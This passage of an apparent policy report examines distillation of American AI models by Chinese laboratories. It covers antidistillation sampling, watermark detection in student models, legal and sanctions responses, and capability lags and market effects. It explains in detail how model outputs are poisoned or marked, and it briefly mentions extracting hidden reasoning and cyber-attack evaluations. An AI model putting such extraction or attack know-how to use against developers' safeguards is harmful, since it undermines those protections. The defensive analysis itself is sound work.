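The agencies acknowledge that some Chinese companies already look for such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. Mistakes also do more harm than they would with a ban, because a customer who loses an account can appeal, while one who receives a slightly worse program may never find out. In the example above, about four fifths of the altered answers would go to honest customers if every account sent the same number of requests.

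### Making every answer poor training data

Antidistillation sampling alters everyone's answers, so it does not depend on identifying the copier. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, describe how it works:

1. The company takes a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student. It calculates which change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a task such as mathematics.
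2. It keeps two copies of the stand-in, one unchanged and one moved a small distance, ε, in the harmful direction.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, both copies give every candidate token a probability. The company computes Δ = (log probability in the harmed copy − log probability in the unchanged copy) / ε.
4. The teacher then chooses its token with chances proportional to p × e^(λΔ), where p is its normal probability for that token and λ sets the strength of the defence.

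Training on a token with a high Δ would tend to make the student worse. If the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with chances of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the chances become about 36% and 64%. Both tokens were already plausible, so the text should still make sense.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and used different 3-billion-parameter models as the stand-in and the student. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems while writing answers that made the student worse than it was before training on them. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student's performance dropped as much. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about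 40%.

This would give ordinary users worse answers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a company to accept. A model that normally answered 90% of questions correctly would drop to 81%, nearly doubling its errors. Answers may also get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that reads unnaturally or is hard to use. The company also has to run the small model twice for every token.

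The protection did not last in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. They tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on normal answers. The strongest version did lasting damage, but only because it had made the teacher so inaccurate.

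### Watermarks that show up in the student

A watermark may help to prove copying, though it does not prevent it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a common type. Before each token, a secret key and the two previous tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary goes on a "green list". The model adds 3 to the raw scores of the green tokens, which multiplies their odds by about 20 and would raise a combined probability of 25%, for example, to 87%. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

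A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the "green" tokens that the watermark favors. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a test for this preference. The owner runs watermarked text through the suspect model, records the token it ranks most likely to come next at each point, and counts how many are green. If the model was not trained on watermarked text, about 25% should be green. Over 100,000 predictions, chance would rarely move the count more than 270 from 25,000, so a count of 26,000 would be overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on such text. The owner has to leave out word sequences that appeared earlier in the text, since a model may just repeat them.

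Sander and colleagues had a Llama model write 100,000 questions and answers, and trained student models on sets in which different shares of the text were watermarked. With only 5% watermarked, the test on a student with open weights gave a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. The evidence was much stronger if the owner had logged all the answers sent to the suspect. If the student had trained on a tenth of those answers, chance would produce the result less than once in 10^30 tries.

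The test is far weaker when the owner can only question the suspect model and read its replies, though many leading Chinese models have open weights, which reduces this problem. Rephrasing is a bigger problem, because Javaheri and colleagues note that it often removes watermarks from text.

The watermark does not make the copy worse. Student models trained entirely on watermarked text averaged 15.7 on a set of tests, against 15.8 for those trained on text without a watermark. Users also lose little when the output is ordinary prose, where many words would fit. Code and calculations are harder to mark, because there is often only one correct next token.

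According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks of American models on "many of the Chinese models". Nobody seems to have published a statistical test supporting this claim. Bessent may have meant looser signs, such as Chinese models that call themselves Claude. Even a real watermark would show only that a model had been trained on answers from American models. Some of those answers could have come from the web, so proving fraud would still require account records.

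### Contracts, property and computer crime

The main American developers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Toner testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the Chinese campaigns as a breach of their terms. They have closed accounts, with the limited success described above. There seems to be no public record that any of them has sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. Such a company would be hard to identify in court, and collecting damages from it would be even harder.

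Critics therefore object that the contracts bind the wrong people. An American start-up that trains on Claude's answers risks a lawsuit it could not afford, while a Chinese rival can collect the same answers through false accounts. American companies do not always obey the contracts either. Sokhansanj (2026) recalls in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Musk also said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

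Claims that copied answers are stolen property look weak under current American law:

- Copyright protects human authorship, and a model is not an author. Sokhansanj argues that giving AI companies rights over outputs would let them control text they did not write.
- Patents cover inventions. Training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method, and the leading developers have not claimed that it does.
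- Trade secrets have to be secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers.

The trade-secret claim is weak, but less so than the other claims. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed against a company accused of collecting huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was public, but together they reproduced much of a private database. Toner sees a possible parallel if a copier uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. Sokhansanj thinks the case is too different because it also involved copied code. A recent lawsuit claimed that tricking a model into revealing hidden information was theft of trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the claim.

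Sokhansanj's view rests partly on the lack of evidence, as of July 2026, that copiers had obtained models' full hidden reasoning. The September advisory lists extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics but doesn't specify how much they obtained. A developer's claim would be considerably stronger if it could show that a rival had taken reasoning the developer had deliberately hidden.

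The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies more clearly to the use of false accounts than to distillation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as covering people who enter parts of a system closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Breaking the terms of service is therefore seldom enough to violate the Act. But a company that loses its access and returns under a false identity has arguably bypassed a barrier. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to reach protected records on a public website. Prosecutors could probably charge some copiers on this theory, though they would struggle to bring anyone from China to trial.

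### Export controls and sanctions

The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Supporters of listing Chinese laboratories regard distillation as a way around the limits on chip sales. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole that lets China copy American models instead of training its own. Just Security argues that technical defences alone will always fail, because a copier gains a great deal and risks almost nothing.

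The department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but according to the advisory, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Listing may have made it harder for the company to buy chips, but it evidently did not stop it from using American models, which it could reach through intermediaries. Other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to avoid the restrictions.

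Just Security recommends escalating sanctions in stages. The government would first add the laboratories to the Entity List, then ban American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power. At the second stage it could also sanction individual executives and the people who run the fraudulent accounts. It would freeze the laboratories' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them only if the copying continued.

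The later stages would hurt Americans too. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. Bessent threatened sanctions in July. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to put the laboratories on the Entity List.

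China has threatened countermeasures. American AI companies sell little there, so punishing them directly would not achieve much. Just Security considers limits on critical mineral exports a more serious possibility, because China has used them before and the United States can barely process some rare earths itself.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

Kratsios sent his memo on distillation (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memo's four commitments. The government will tell American AI companies what it knows about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign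 copiers accountable.

The memorandum imposed no penalties. IAPS, a policy institute that favours intervention, called in *AI Distillation Attacks* for specific ways to hold copiers accountable and for a policy that links distillation to chip controls. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that in June Trump signed a separate memorandum on military AI that also orders protection of the leading models from Chinese distillation.

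The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. It would do the following:

- The government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models, and the networks that supplied their accounts.
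- It would publish their names and report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List. The president could also impose sanctions, but would not have to.

In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031.

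Critics focus on how the bill defines the offence. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("Doubts over US bill to block AI model theft, which may hinder innovation"), reports concern that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect change what counts as a federal offence by editing its own terms. 何 also warns that the public list could be based on AI companies' own accusations, and suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, publishing a summary of the evidence in each case, and explicitly protecting open models and safety research.

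Measures to prevent copying could hinder ordinary research, because academics routinely train models on commercial models' answers. Toner describes such training as widely accepted as long as the academics don't build a competitor. Fedasiuk says that if outputs could never be used as training data, two or three large developers would benefit at everyone else's expense.

Supporters reply that they are not trying to ban distillation. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, and Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, would aim them at industrial-scale fraud. That answers most of the objection, provided the final law contains the same limit. The proposed requirement to prove account fraud would be a better safeguard than officials' assurances.

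Hansen argues for the bill on different grounds, saying that slowing Chinese laboratories would give American ones more time to make their models safe. That argument depends on how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories, which nobody outside the laboratories knows. Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing centre to measure this before Congress creates stronger rules. The assessment the bill requires could supply some of the evidence, since Just Security expects it to examine how much each laboratory relies on distillation.

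A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models, a distinction that also worries critics of the other bill.

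One of its sponsors, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending, a ten- to twentyfold saving. Epoch AI estimated that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold, so if Harrigan is right, much of the saving must come from other advantages of following a leader.

### Sharing information between companies

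A copier that spreads its requests over several American companies may not look suspicious to any one of them. The companies could detect such copying by comparing payment details, network addresses and patterns of requests. The advisory recommends that they do this together with cloud platforms and resellers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies were holding back because they were unsure what competition law allows. That law restricts what competitors may tell one another, because they could use the information to fix prices or divide up customers. Just Security says narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, but expects cautious company lawyers to slow them down until the government confirms this.

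In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote an exemption into law the next year. Just Security recommends the same two steps for distillation. Toner and Sokhansanj also favour sharing, although each either doubts that distillation is the main reason for China's progress or wants better evidence that it is. The records companies would share also help them catch fraudsters and hackers, so sharing them would be useful even if distillation turned out to matter little. One risk is that a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them.

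Some Chinese observers see the cooperation as hostile. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum and the Forum's work as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease over China's open models.

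## Commercial competition when the leader can be copied

An AI developer earns most from a new model while no rival can match it. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. Cheap open-weight models have won a large share of the traffic on one major marketplace, but use of American models there has kept growing. There is little sign so far that copying has stopped anyone from paying for the next advance.

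### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between 2023 and early 2026, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models from any country were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, compared with three months in an October 2025 estimate.

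The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the index works. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of this method, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

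If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 145 should score about 38%, and one with 155 about 62%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, and the index accounts for some tests being harder than others.

A follower's lag is the time since the leaders first reached its score. scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But the plausible range for the estimate was 153.9 to 158.2. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so that range covers nearly four months of progress.

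A leader may care more about how long its newest model will stay ahead. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. New releases could easily prove this prediction wrong.

Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers programming, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. It examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and a Z.ai model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute compared hacking skills alone in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

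| Source | What it compared with the leaders | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI | Hacking skills of the same two models | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

In 2025 the British institute had found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap there seems to have narrowed.

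Some observers think the lag has almost disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions on copiers, responded to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

The newest figures on the performance gap between Chinese and US models conflict. In October 2026 the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence had reported 6% for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But in late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of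 chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Differences in percentage scores are the weaker measure of a lead, because they shrink when a test becomes too easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's sets of mathematics problems. On CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

### Why benchmarks may flatter copies

V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained for the ones CAISI kept private. Outsiders can't check those private tests, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. But CAISI also published the results on which DeepSeek did as well as the Americans, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

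Any developer can train for a public test, whether or not it copies the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can build reinforcement learning exercises that closely resemble such a test. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks these analysts chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

A copier is also limited to learning from the answers that the leader is willing to sell. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps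 on average, and the American leaders completed 28.5.

The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do. A rival that questioned the public versions would therefore have collected few examples of successful attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Or Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming and office work. Kimi K3 was still better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

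### What a lead is worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until rivals match it, and nothing after that. A seven-month lead brings in $1.4 billion, a profit of $400 million, while a four-month lead brings in $800 million, a loss of $200 million. The developer breaks even at five months, so a change of a few weeks in the lead could determine whether the model is profitable.

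The sum leaves out several things:

- Running costs. If half of the revenue pays for the computers that answer customers, the developer needs a ten-month lead to break even. These costs tend to fall over time, which helps the leader but also lets rivals charge less.
- Loyal customers. A known brand, reliable service and the trouble of switching all keep some customers from leaving. If the developer kept a fifth of its revenue after rivals caught up, a four-month lead would pay off after five more months.
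- Reuse. Much of the research and data behind one model also helps with the next.
- Other leaders. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a model every 51 days on average. A seven-month lead over China earns an American company much less if another American company catches up in two.

Customers have been less loyal to closed models than they once seemed. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text there, although they cost around six times as much as open models that performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four main American developers handled 23%. The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, but the fall is too large for this difference to explain much of it.

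OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch. A bank that has checked a supplier's security and signed a contract has more to lose by leaving, and a freely downloadable model does not come with a company to hold responsible. The fall on OpenRouter therefore probably overstates what happened in the rest of the market.

### How investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot gave investors a reason to reconsider what a lead was worth when they released R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga compares share prices around the two releases.

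| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but the losses fell on different companies. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its closest equivalent. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and sold Nvidia shares.

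Kimi K3 was not a bargain of that kind. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5, but Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5, but only $712 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Taboga concludes that investors learned of another credible supplier at roughly the existing price. Z.ai and MiniMax were the most exposed because they sold similar models and had little else to sell. Alibaba has many other businesses, and its share price hardly moved.

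These are raw price changes, and other news affected them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The contrast between Nvidia in the first case and Z.ai in the second is large enough to be informative, but nobody can say how much of each fall the new model caused.

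The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, as cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them.

Taboga concludes that open models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. A company with only a good model is vulnerable, but one that also has customers, computing capacity, private data and contracts can keep earning after a rival matches its model.

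### American companies that learn from Chinese models

American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then started supervised training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could learn from it without breaking Moonshot's terms, whereas using GPT or Claude this way would have violated their developers' terms. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

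Many smaller companies build directly on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Taboga points to Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

American developers can also learn from Chinese research papers. Thinking Machines' work on having a teacher model grade a student model's own answers, described earlier, drew on results that Qwen's developers had published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably read the same papers, but they publish so little about their own training that outsiders can't tell how much of this research they have used.

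This dependence has risks for the Americans. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it, but would fall behind if no newer ones were released. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Sequoia proposes that American developers sell approved companies the right to train on their models' answers, perhaps limited to older models and excluding the most dangerous skills. The start-ups Sequoia backs would benefit from this. Still, the leading developers would earn something from being copied, which they don't when rivals use false accounts.

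### Keeping the best models internal

Rivals can't collect answers from a model that its developer keeps internal, but they can hire people who worked on it, steal its weights or reach the same level through their own research. The developer can still use the model to speed up its own research or to train smaller models for sale.

The cost depends on how rivals catch up. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and selected organisations got access on 7 April. Ordinary customers had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. At $200 million a month, as in the earlier example, a delay of three and a half months would hold back about $700 million in sales.

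If rivals need a model's answers to match it, they can't start until the developer releases it, so delaying the release only postpones the $700 million. If they are catching up through their own work, the lead shrinks during the delay and the developer loses that revenue. In that case, a developer that kept a model internal throughout a seven-month lead would earn nothing from being ahead. Chinese developers appear to do some of both, so a delay probably costs the leader part of the revenue and postpones the rest.

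After Kimi K3's release, some commentators suspected that American developers were keeping finished models in reserve. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which immediately topped a widely used ranking. Taboga wrote in October that this fitted the theory but no public evidence confirmed it. scaling01 also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, because the companies were unsure what the law would allow for models that could help with hacking or weapons.

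scaling01 presumed that two of these models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6, had already finished training. If customers had been able to use them in July, the blogger argued, nobody would have thought that Chinese developers were catching up.

If American companies hold back their best models, whatever the reason, Chinese developers could overtake the best American models on sale and win their customers while remaining well behind the models those companies have not released. Every measure of lag given above would then understate the American lead, because testers can mostly compare only released models.

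### Does copying keep prices low or discourage investment?

Copying can benefit customers by giving them more suppliers and lower prices. It can also hurt them later if developers stop funding advances that rivals will soon match. Patent law is meant to balance these two effects, but it offers AI developers little protection against distillation, as explained in the previous section.

There is strong evidence that competition has increased. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. Usage on OpenRouter also spread across more companies. But developers kept some of their particular strengths, so customers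 still had reasons to choose one over another. The study does not show how much copying contributed to these changes.

At the developers' list prices, hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably cost the British institute $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much as the $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 was released five months before V4 Pro. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in a test of people's preferences while costing 40% less.

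People who fear for investment worry about the same figures. In *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Axios asks how long American companies can keep charging premium prices. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are also catching up faster. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, both early models in the current period of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving with each era, which is a bold reading of three eras. Six months is well over half of 8.5, but the time is clearly falling.

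Leading developers have nevertheless kept growing. Use of the four main American developers' closed models on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Total use grew more than a hundredfold, so their share fell from 64% to 23%. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, the period in which open models caught up fastest. Nvidia's sales show that companies were still spending heavily on computing power.

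Taboga sees a precedent in open-source software, which spread in the 1990s. Free programs did not put commercial software companies out of business. Cheap components helped the whole market grow, and many companies made money from support, hosting and extra features. The comparison is weaker for the cost of the next advance, because volunteers could write much of the free software in their spare time, while a leading AI model requires a very large investment before anyone can use it.

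Fast growth may also be hiding the damage from copying. While the market is expanding this quickly, a company can lose most of its share and still sell more each year, but not once growth slows. If the leaders then spent less on new models, the companies that depend on copying would suffer too, because they would have fewer new abilities to learn from. So far, the evidence that copying lowers prices is stronger than the evidence that it discourages investment. The leaders' falling shares of traffic are only weak evidence of harm, and cuts in their spending on new models while rivals were still gaining on them would be much stronger evidence.
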